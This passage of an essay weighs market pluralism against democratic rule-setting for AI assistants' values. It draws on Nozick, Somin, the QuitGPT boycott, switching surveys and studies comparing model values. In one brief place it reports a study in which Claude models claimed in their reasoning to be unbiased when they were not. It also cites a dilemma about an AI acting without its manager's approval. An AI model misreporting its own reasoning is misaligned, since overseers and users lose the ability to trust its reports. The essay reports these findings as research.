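Under market pluralism, each user can choose a provider but not the common rules that all providers follow. Bader accepts that the same is true of Nozick's framework. He quotes a critic, Fowler, who says that the communities see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them". Bader replies that any framework does this to people who would prefer a different one. Having no framework would impose no ideals, but it would satisfy only anarchists.

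The best defence of excluding preferences about the framework from Nozick's test is that these preferences can't all be satisfied together, just as the strict sect's wishes about its neighbours can't. Bader adds that people can still choose common rules. Catholic providers, for example, could form a league with strict standards, and secular providers could stay out. Everyone's wishes about joining such a league can in principle be satisfied, because it binds only its members. For the same reason, a league for balanced assistants couldn't bind residents who prefer partisan ones.

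This defence explains why a utopia can't be built from everyone's wishes about the framework, but not what a real society should do with those wishes. Some framework will still prevail there, and if nobody's preference counts, the result is the one that supporters of the minimal state wanted. People can still have equal votes when they can't all get their way, and a democratic critic would say that this is when they need them most.

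A defender of Nozick can reply that only the minimal state leaves room for every kind of association that people might want. But the 100 residents would gladly give up some of that room for a better debate. It is also hard to classify their wish as being about their own lives or about other people's, because each of them wants a decent debate where she lives and can have it only if other people use different assistants.

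### Voting with one's feet

The law professor Ilya Somin (2015) argues in *Democracy, Foot Voting, and the Case for Limiting Federal Power* that people have more political freedom, and make better-informed choices, when they can vote with their feet. In *Foot Voting and the Future of Liberty*, he counts moving within a federal system, migrating to another country and choosing in the private sector as foot voting, so choosing an AI provider would qualify.

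Somin's main argument is about knowledge. One ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, as Law & Liberty's *The Challenge of Political Ignorance to American Democracy* explains. Suppose the better result is worth $10,000 to a voter and her ballot has one chance in a million of securing it. Working out which result is better is worth at most one cent to her. Choosing a better assistant might be worth only $50, but she gets the full benefit, so comparing a few is worthwhile. Somin's *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* draws the same contrast between voters and people who move between states, and is sceptical about efforts to teach voters more.

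The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. If the better result would also bring $100 each to 10 million of her fellow citizens, a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth $1,000. She then has a good reason to inform herself, but finding out what is good for 10 million strangers is much harder than finding out which assistant she likes.

Somin also points out in the Cato Institute's *Voting with Our Feet* that one person's freedom to choose this way doesn't reduce anyone else's. In an election, the losing side, such as the town's ten dissenters, has to accept the winners' choice.

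His argument about knowledge works less well when people share the outcome. A resident who gives up her partisan assistant loses 2 points and gains 0.1 from the better debate. In the country of 50 million, she would gain one five-millionth of a point from it. She decides which assistant she has, but she has about as little influence over the public debate as one voter has over an election. A ballot has an advantage here because she can vote for a rule that binds everyone, without giving something up alone.

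Somin (2013), in *Of Parties, Moving Costs, Hedgehogs, and Foxes*, accepts that some problems are so large that only a national government, or even a global arrangement, can deal with them, and that moving will always cost something. But he notes that Denmark, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Singapore are among the best-governed countries and are smaller than many American states, so a great deal of power could be transferred to smaller governments before their size became a serious disadvantage.

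Warren defends exit on democratic grounds. He argues that making oneself heard in a large society takes education, organisation and time, so people without them usually stay silent. Leaving can be an easy and effective way for them to exert power, and he thinks democratic theorists have been wrong to treat it as belonging only in markets. He wants governments to make exit available to everyone, for instance through vouchers, so his argument supports the subsidies that Nozick's minimal state rules out. It doesn't show that exit can replace voting, though, because vouchers would get the ten dissenters their assistant without giving them a say over the hospital.

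Others would let people choose among whole systems of law. In *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, Vallier (2018) addresses liberals who think a law is legitimate only if the state can justify it to every citizen. Most of them rely on public discussion to achieve this. Vallier would add federalism, because people who leave a legal order they find unjustified put pressure on it to change, sometimes more effectively than discussion does.

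The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that nobody knows enough to say what a perfectly just society would be like, and that people with different perspectives learn more by living under different arrangements. Cheang and Ho build on Gaus and Kukathas, and deny that democracy deserves any special status. Some of their jurisdictions could be democratic, and others could give power to officials chosen on merit.

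They have two arguments that bear on AI. The first is that even a group with a common tradition may not know what it wants from a shared rule. According to an ancient Chinese critic, Confucius's followers split after his death into eight factions that each claimed to teach what he had taught. A law requiring a "Confucian" assistant would have to choose among such factions. The second is that people often follow customs they couldn't explain or defend in a public debate. A national consultation on model values would therefore favour people who are good at writing submissions.

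Choosing a jurisdiction would solve part of the town's problem, because someone who moves to another town leaves the bad debate behind, at least if the debate is mostly local. But moving house is far harder than changing provider.

### When the majority writes the rules

Market pluralists have good reason to fear what a majority would do with common rules. In the town, all 100 residents might support a law requiring balanced assistants. But somebody would then have to decide which questions have two sides, and a majority of 60 could vote that the questions they agree on have only one. The order on "woke AI" showed how a government can define neutrality with one ideology in mind.

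Some governments go further and require models to endorse particular claims, and developers have to obey or leave the market (Kazeev and Phan 2026). *Position*, Kazeev and Phan's paper arguing that AI should not simply reflect people's preferences, treats this as worse than a law that makes a model leave something out. Europe's "right to be forgotten", for example, lets people have some information about themselves delisted from search results. A provider can follow a law like that as narrowly as possible and tell users that it applies, but it can't obey a law that requires false claims and keep the model honest. A constitution could therefore let the majority require disclosure, and sometimes omission, but forbid it to make models endorse a claim.

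A majority can also override people without meaning to. In Anthropic's Collective Constitution experiment, members of the public proposed principles for an AI model and voted on them. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, objects that the majority's choices went into the model even when substantial minorities had voted against them.

Both sides of this dispute can cite the American South. Voting with Our Feet describes how millions of African Americans left the states that enforced racial segregation, where most of them had no effective vote. Exit worked for them when local politics had failed. But for those who stayed, segregation ended because federal courts and Congress imposed common rules on the states. Some white parents then tried to use exit to escape those rules.

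### A democratic minimum with a market above it

Many people on both sides could accept a mixed position in which a democratic authority sets minimum standards for every provider and users choose freely among the providers that meet them. Lehrer's common rules against serious harm already resemble such standards. The two sides would then disagree about what the standards should include and who should decide.

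The economist Glen Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, draws the line with a principle of subsidiarity. A group controls what mainly concerns its own members, and a broader authority deals mostly with relations between groups, using rules that don't favour any of them. In the town, this would let a church decide how its assistant talks about sin, while all the residents decided how the hospital ranks patients. The principle is harder to apply to the partisan assistants, because each one mainly concerns its user, but together they concern everyone. Weyl also wants groups to answer to their own members, which few AI companies do.

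Kazeev and Phan propose a fuller minimum. A model should solve the user's problem competently while being accurate, honest and respectful of the law. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It shouldn't help anyone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal. Beyond this minimum, models could differ in language, manners and a wide range of reasonable trade-offs between values.

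But Kazeev and Phan would set the floor by outside standards, such as how well a model's forecasts turn out, rather than by vote, because people who accept bribery might vote to allow it. A democratic critic will ask who chooses those standards. The floor may also forbid more than it seems to. Kazeev and Phan say a model is being dishonest when it strategically leaves things out to win approval. That might rule out the town's partisan assistants, and perhaps a religious assistant that gives only its own church's view because its users like that.

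Caputo's answer to vague rules comes from the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but somebody has to decide whether it also covers bicycles, or an ambulance coming for a heart attack victim. Each decision guides the next, and the rule's meaning gradually becomes definite. Caputo proposes that when members of the public consider a principle for AI, a language model should generate examples of what the principle would require, and they should say which ones match what they meant.

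This could help people agree on a minimum without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". In the town, the 60 and the 30 might all want an assistant to mention pain relief to anyone who asks about a dying parent. The 60 would want it because they think people should know all their options, and the 30 because it may keep someone from choosing death. Caputo hasn't tested the method, and he expects that some disputes really are about values and examples won't settle them.

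The voting rule matters too. Weyl thinks an idea deserves more weight if its support comes from several different groups, even if the number of supporters is the same. Suppose two proposed rules each have 65 supporters in the town. The first has the support of all 60 people in the largest group, 5 of the 30 in the next and none of the 10 in the smallest. The second has the support of 40 of the 60, 18 of the 30 and 7 of the 10. Weyl's principle favours the second rule because it has a majority in every group. Weighting support this way makes it harder for the largest group to write its own views into the minimum. A two-thirds requirement would also protect minorities, but it would let 34 residents block a rule that the other 66 needed.

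It is also unclear who should have a vote. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, compares giving a say to everyone a decision affects with giving it only to those subject to an authority's rules. He thinks the narrower principle is too closely tied to nation states to deal with how people now depend on one another across borders. A teacher in Nairobi who relies on an American AI assistant isn't subject to American law, but a law on how American providers train their models could change what her pupils learn. Giving her a vote in American elections is hardly practical, so letting the people affected by a minimum help set it would require some kind of international agreement.

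### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement of this kind. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". His main fear is that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction.

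Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027. It wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

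Most of this is compatible with setting minimum rules democratically and letting the market decide the rest. The guardrails don't cover how an assistant should discuss abortion or assisted dying, so providers could continue to differ on these subjects. They also don't cover partisan assistants and public debate. The promise that AI will be a force for good is vague enough that a future government could interpret it broadly, and the wish in the document that AI should do "what we want" leaves unclear who "we" are.

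The claim that elected governments should decide is also hard to apply to the G20, because its members include China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote their governments out. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's plan needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20's members may also want different things from an agreement. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in North Carolina three months earlier, opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth.

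Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until such a law passes, British voters can influence the minimum mainly through what their ministers negotiate with other governments. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in testing their models.

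## Can users leave, and do providers respond?

Taylor's defence of markets assumes that users can leave a provider they dislike and that the provider would rather change than lose them. The egalitarian critics doubt that many users can leave. Two surveys and a large boycott provide some evidence.

### How many assistants people use

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited AI users in late 2025 through technology forums, mostly on Reddit, and through professional networks, and received 388 responses. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers about the systems they used, 82.4 percent had used two or more in the previous six months, and 52.9 percent three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, because a user can open another browser tab.

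The market looks more settled in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou 2026). Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 through the online panel Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the estimated ages and education of American AI users. The main assistant, meaning the one that handles most of a person's tasks, was ChatGPT for 58 percent of them, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent.

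The samples explain part of the difference. In the earlier survey, nearly 80 percent of respondents used AI daily or almost daily, and about half were developers or students. People who answer a survey on an AI forum are probably also more eager than most people to try new systems.

But the surveys mostly differ because they measured different things. Four in five of Zou's respondents had also tried a second assistant. They had used an average of 2.9 assistants in the past month (the sum of the shares who had used each of eight assistants), close to the earlier survey's average of 2.8 over six months. Relying on several assistants is much less common, with only about 43 percent of Zou's respondents naming different main assistants for different tasks, such as coding and personal advice.

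Phone data give an even lower figure. The analytics firm Apptopia estimates that one in five AI users uses more than one AI app (cited in Fortune, 2026), though this misses people who open a second assistant in a browser. So most users have some experience of an alternative, but fewer than half depend on one for anything in particular. Someone who opens Gemini once a month knows she could switch to it, but may not know how it would handle the questions she usually asks ChatGPT.

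Neither survey measures how many people wanted to leave a provider and couldn't. Both recruited only current or recent users, so they exclude people who have given up AI altogether. Awan and colleagues asked about switching, but the numbers are small. 14 of 45 Claude users had moved from another main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT.

They also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond if the price rose by 25 percent. About 44 percent said they would keep their plan, 22 percent would move to a cheaper one, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 15 percent would stop using AI tools. These are predictions about a price rise, which is much easier to notice than a change in how an assistant discusses euthanasia. The survey question closest to values was why people adopted each system. The 26 Grok users rated its content policy as their most important reason, at 3.69 out of 5,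 but that shows what attracted them, not what would make them leave.

### A concentrated market that still moves

A few providers serve most users. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the end of May 2026. ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the world market, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, a total of 84 percent. Time spent in assistant apps was even more concentrated, with ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounting for nearly 90 percent in the first quarter of the year, according to Sensor Tower's estimates.

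But ChatGPT, the leader, no longer has more than half of the market, as it did until the start of the year. This shift shows that many people can choose a different assistant, but not that providers treat them better as a result. Hirschman's three makers of unsafe cars could swap customers every year without improving. To find out whether leaving changes a provider's behavior, we need a case in which many people left for a known reason.

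### The QuitGPT boycott

In early February 2026 some ChatGPT users began urging others to cancel their subscriptions under the hashtag #QuitGPT. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* traces the campaign to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Critics also objected that the US immigration agency ICE was using a tool built on GPT-4 in its hiring. Other users thought ChatGPT had become long-winded and preachy. The 700,000 in the headline is the organisers' own unverified count of pledges.

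A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then gave the campaign a bigger cause. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two uses on 26 February and explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The first was mass surveillance of Americans. The law already lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, because he thought current models were too unreliable for this.

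According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. Market pluralism allows the Pentagon to buy from another provider, and Amodei accepted that it could. Forcing a company to supply a model without its safeguards would be different, because the state would then be setting a private provider's terms.

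Anthropic lost its contract the next day, a Friday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and published the main terms on Saturday. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that the contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and using the models to direct autonomous weapons, and had more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier contract. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters and staff involved.

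The boycott's organisers called this a corrupt deal. Euronews (2026) reports that they recommended Claude, Gemini and several smaller assistants that they considered more private, and strongly advised against Grok.

### How many people left

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people left ChatGPT over the company's deal with the Pentagon. The boycott organisers' total rose to 2.5 million, but The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* explains that it combined pledges on a website, shares on social media and data on app use. Someone could pledge and share a post but keep using ChatGPT.

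The best early figures are Sensor Tower's estimates, which the company published in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday 28 February, removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 percent from the day before. This is the most widely quoted number from the boycott, but we can't tell from it how many people left without knowing the usual number of removals. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on Saturday and a further 5 percent on Sunday. Some of that may have been an ordinary weekend dip, since daily users were only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 percent on Monday.

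Claude went to the top of Apple's American app chart, which is a public ranking rather than an estimate. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, a small loss for OpenAI, Claude's mobile audience would have more than doubled.

For the following months, Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and the company's briefing the next month estimate each app's share of daily users in the United States.

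| App | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 40–45% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Gemini | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |

Apptopia gives no exact February figure for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's share was falling and first went below 40 percent in March. Claude kept its new users through April and added more, so its gain outlasted the first weekend's curiosity. But the boycott can't explain all of the change. March was the fourth month in a row that ChatGPT's share fell, so the decline began before both the campaign and the Pentagon dispute. Claude also gained 11.6 points between January and April while ChatGPT lost 7.2, so part of Claude's gain came from other apps.

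The anger outlasted the news coverage. Futurism reports Sensor Tower's estimate that removals of the ChatGPT app were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier, and still 132 percent higher in April. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign was still recruiting in June, but by then ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users.

### Whether the companies changed

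OpenAI changed its contract within three days. On 2 March it announced new wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. Altman later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Futurism.

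The new wording was a concession on the point that had angered people most. But OpenAI kept the contract and its permission for "all lawful purposes", and the new clauses forbid only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. How much they prevent depends on how a court would read those words and whether anyone outside the Pentagon would find out about a breach.

It is also unclear how much the users who left influenced OpenAI's response. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's own employees had publicly questioned the deal. Skilled staff are expensive to replace, and they could complain from inside the company, so OpenAI faced voice from employees and exit by users at the same time. Some of the employees' influence may also have come from the possibility that they would leave too.

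Anthropic had taken its position before the new customers arrived, so they rewarded its conduct but didn't cause it. It is also unclear how much the dispute changed what the Pentagon did. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) noted in April that the American military was reportedly still using Claude in its operations while the conflict continued.

The boycott bears on the objection that exit does nothing for people who never chose a system. Many of those who left ChatGPT were protesting what the Pentagon might do to others, so users can sometimes act on behalf of people who have no subscription to cancel. But they were reacting to a widely reported government contract, so we can't tell from the boycott whether they would leave over a gradual change in how an assistant answers moral questions.

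### What a user loses by leaving

An assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user, which also makes it harder to leave. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that users who have spent years telling an assistant about their work, worries and relationships will find switching psychologically as well as practically difficult, because a new assistant would have none of that history. It also predicts that the largest companies will benefit most from this, but that their advantage will be smaller where users can take their history with them.

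Developers who build products on a provider's model also pay to switch, because a provider charges much less to reread text that its servers have recently stored. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested this by sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had already stored them and to a Qwen model that hadn't. For a history of 200,000 tokens, moving to Qwen cost about 26 times as much as staying with DeepSeek.

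The penalty for leaving is smaller than this suggests, because Qwen was the cheaper provider. If DeepSeek charged $1 to read the history for the first time, it would charge about 2 cents to read it again, and Qwen would charge about 56 cents for its first reading. The developer gives up DeepSeek's discount by switching, but she can get one from Qwen once it has stored the history. A person with a monthly subscription doesn't see these charges.

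The effect of habit is harder to measure. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 139 ChatGPT users rated it, and 100 of them had never used another assistant before it. Those 100 gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another assistant gave it 2.82. The first group may have got used to ChatGPT's manner and judged other assistants by it. Or people who look for an alternative to their first assistant may be harder to please. A single survey isn't enough to separate these explanations.

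Few heavy users give up AI. Apptopia found that about 68 percent of the most frequent users of AI apps were still in that group a month later, and that almost none of the rest had stopped using AI. Half of the least frequent users stopped each month. These figures cover AI apps as a whole, so they don't show that heavy users stay with one company. They fit the republican worry that users will need some provider, although people may keep using AI just because they like it.

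Some users are attached to a particular model, whose qualities they cannot take with them in an export file. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed posts by people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o and found that they discussed both where they could move and which of the model's qualities would be difficult to replace.

Finding out about alternatives takes effort too. Zou found that 41 percent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it placed it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76 percent of its users. Trying it may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Many users also don't know their present provider's policies, so they can't leave over them. More than 80 percent worried about how companies use their conversations, yet about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained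 on those conversations. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves, even when Zou compared people who were equally worried.

### What people can take with them

Companies that want new customers have a reason to make switching easier. Lee mentions that Claude had recently gained a feature for importing memories when the boycott began. Andrews (2026) reports in *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* that users could bring their chat histories, prompts and working context with them. Andrews also found that switching was somewhat harder because Claude's free plan allowed fewer messages than ChatGPT's. That limit matters most to people who can't pay, for whom the option to leave was already worth the least.

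The law helps some users take their data with them when they switch providers. Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable form, and have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. This right covers a user's own messages more clearly than the conclusions an assistant has drawn about her. It also doesn't oblige the new provider to use the data it receives, so the new assistant could ignore even a complete record of her conversations.

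Another approach is to keep the history away from the provider. In *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, Dash (2026) argues that people should reach AI models through open tools that no large AI company controls and that can switch between models at any time. Businesses already demand this flexibility. Dash admits that the free alternatives are still too clunky and technical for ordinary users.

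### When somebody else chooses

Many people use an assistant that their employer or school picked. In Zou's survey, 20 percent of Copilot's users had a plan that their workplace or school paid for, compared with 11 percent of Claude's and 7 percent of ChatGPT's. Only 28 percent of Copilot's paying users paid for it themselves. An office worker can use a different assistant at home, but her employer may not let her put work files into it.

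Makers of other software also choose models for their customers. The investor Tunguz writes that Salesforce, whose software many companies use to track their customers, made Claude the default model in its main product and in the messaging service Slack. He describes such arrangements as take-it-or-leave-it. A sales team that disliked Claude's answers would have to weigh them against everything else Salesforce does for it, and moving a company's customer records takes much more work than moving one person's chats.

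An intermediary can also protect its users by dealing with several providers. Tunguz reports that OpenAI cut off the coding tool Cursor on 12 November 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the company that makes it. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract by Musk's companies. Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models in Cursor lost them because of a dispute they had no part in. But these models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic increased the tool's access to Claude the same day. A tool that depended on OpenAI alone would have had no models left.

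Cursor's case also shows that providers can leave their customers. Anthropic has done this on a larger scale. Amodei says in his statement about the Pentagon that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Kukathas's principles would protect such refusals. But a right to leave doesn't help a customer whose provider leaves first, and several providers may refuse her for the same reason.

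Sometimes a government decides whether users can keep using a model. According to Tunguz, an American export order that required checks on users' nationality made Anthropic's Fable model unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks in the summer of 2026. Users abroad lost access regardless of what they or Anthropic thought of the model's values.

Models that people can download are the usual remedy for cut-offs, but their owners can set conditions too. Tunguz describes two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Anyone may use the smaller one freely, but companies with more than $10 billion in revenue must pass a security review before offering the larger one as a commercial service. Such a rule affects people who depend on a company to host the model because they can't run it on their own machines.

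### How to test whether exit protects users

On this evidence, exit gives users some protection when a provider does something conspicuous that many of them dislike at once. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within days, and it had likewise restored GPT-4o for paying users in 2025. There is much less reason to think exit protects a small group, people whose employer chose their assistant, or anyone whose provider changes a model's values without their noticing.

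An experiment could tell us more about how much protection ordinary users have than further figures on market share would. When a provider next changes how its assistant handles a disputed subject, researchers could find 1,000 users who know about the change and dislike it, and offer a random half of them a free subscription to a rival and help with moving their history. Suppose that within three months, 50 of the 500 users without the offer leave, and 250 of the 500 with it. The obstacles that the offer removed would then be keeping about 40 percent of these dissatisfied users from leaving. If the numbers were 50 and 60, those obstacles would matter little, and users would be staying for other reasons.

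To find out whether providers respond, researchers would also need records of many such changes, including how many users complained, how many left and whether the provider reversed its decision. If providers reversed decisions mainly when users left, Taylor's case for exit would be much stronger. If they did so just as often when users complained but stayed, users would have more reason to want a say in the provider's decisions than an easier way to leave.

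## Do competing providers offer different values?

A user gains little from being able to switch assistants easily if the next one gives her the same answers. In the town of 100, the 30 who oppose assisted dying are no better off with five providers than with one if all five serve the 60. Researchers have compared the values of dozens of models, and some found them almost identical while others found large differences.

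### Models that look alike

The strongest evidence that providers offer similar values comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit on work, money, study, relationships and ethics. Two language models wrote possible responses to each request, and each response expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, then chose among four responses at a time. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value and calculated the correlation between each pair of models, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. The correlation was at least 0.99 for every pair of models, but ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people in a group of 47 Americans.

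Some of this contrast comes from the method. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions and each person answered about 110, so chance affects the people's profiles much more. But chance is unlikely to explain a score as low as −0.79. The models' average profile also closely matched the people's average (0.99). The models chose much as the average participant did, which doesn't help somebody whose values are far from average.

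*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) found a similar pattern with ten models from nine companies. It had the models choose between pairs of acts and scored the acts with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Acts involving authority scored highest for eight models, and acts involving loyalty for the other two. Sanctity, the concern with purity and the sacred, came last for all ten. But the gaps were small. Authority averaged 1,019 and sanctity 972, a lead with which a chess player would win about 57 percent of the time. Still, someone who cares most about sanctity would find no close match among the ten.

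The best-known study of how similar different models' responses are is about creativity more than values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They used software to score how close the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models were 71 to 82 percent similar on average, depending on the pair. A DeepSeek model and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

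*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores make the models look more alike than they are. Two responses to the same request typically score about 70 percent even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Some of the similarity is real, because the original study's pairs scored above 80 percent two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, four in five responses compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Models that use the same metaphor may also disagree on moral questions such as euthanasia.

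### Models that differ

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for disagreement between models. They had models write over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The assistant has to choose between following the instruction and protecting the business. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a Claude model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

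At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests. Most of the models were split on over 70,000, which is stronger evidence of different values because twelve models form 66 pairs and some pair will often disagree. Anthropic's models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Google's emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's efficiency. However, OpenAI's own five models also disagreed strongly on more than 20,000 requests, so some of these differences are between models rather than companies.

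Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested this less directly by asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. The researchers then had each model rate, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. Chinese, Russian, Arab and Western models favoured different figures, and the same model's ratings also varied with the language.

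Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini described figures associated with equality and the environment more favourably, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model favoured advocates for sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's favoured advocates of central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was targeting the Chinese market and Alibaba an international one.

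By 2026 the American models grouped differently, at least on Swedish politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in that year's Swedish election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions. GPT mostly wrote balanced text, and Grok differed on several proposals about migration, crime and gender. The six chatbots therefore offered Swedish voters roughly three approaches.

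A system's approach to one subject is also a poor guide to its approach to another. Timoneda found that DeepSeek refused to take a position on abortion about three-quarters of the time but readily took one on Catalan independence, where it mostly agreed with the user. Grok leaned against independence regardless of who was asking. A user who chose an assistant for the way it handles abortion might therefore dislike the way it handles Catalan independence.

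### How both findings can be true

Models with the same average values can disagree in every case. Suppose two assistants advise on the same 100 conflicts between honesty and loyalty. One chooses honesty in the first 50 and loyalty in the rest, and the other does the reverse. Each chooses honesty half the time, so their profiles are identical, but they never give the same advice. Huang and colleagues compared overall profiles, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared answers to individual requests they had designed to be difficult.

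Averages can also hide differences in how assistants treat people, even when users would notice them at once. Timoneda points out that an assistant could average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 by refusing to take sides, by giving everybody a balanced answer or by agreeing with each user.

Whether providers differ depends most of all on the subject. On climate change and Nazism, five of Timoneda's six systems kept to their positions whatever the user thought. A market pluralist has no reason to regret this, since people don't need a choice of assistants that accommodate mistakes about the climate. They do need a choice on questions such as abortion, where the six systems behaved in quite different ways.

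Some apparent differences in values may come from how a question is worded. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models on three dilemmas, including one in which an AI system could stop a chemical leak only by acting without its manager's approval. Rewording a dilemma without changing anything morally relevant shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Two providers' models that give different answers to one version of a question may well swap answers when it is reworded.

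Other differences are hard for users to see. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values influence their answers to practical questions, including rough numerical estimates. The values included preferences for morally good outcomes and for the company that made the model. Qwen models explained how their values had biased an estimate, while Claude models claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased when they were not.

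### What draws providers together

Companies train their models on much of the same public text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and text written by other models may explain why different models' responses are so similar, though companies disclose too little for anyone to be sure. A model trained on a rival's output is likely to pick up some of the judgements in it.

The ratings that companies collect can further narrow the range of values on offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that a model cannot learn certain preferences from ratings collected in the usual way. Raters choose among the answers they see, so if all of these treat assisted dying as a private choice, a rater who thinks it is wrong cannot express that view.

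Large companies also have more reason to avoid taking sides because, as Timoneda notes, an assistant with hundreds of millions of users attracts far more scrutiny than a niche one. Laws also limit how much providers within a country can differ. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese provider can't compete by rejecting them.

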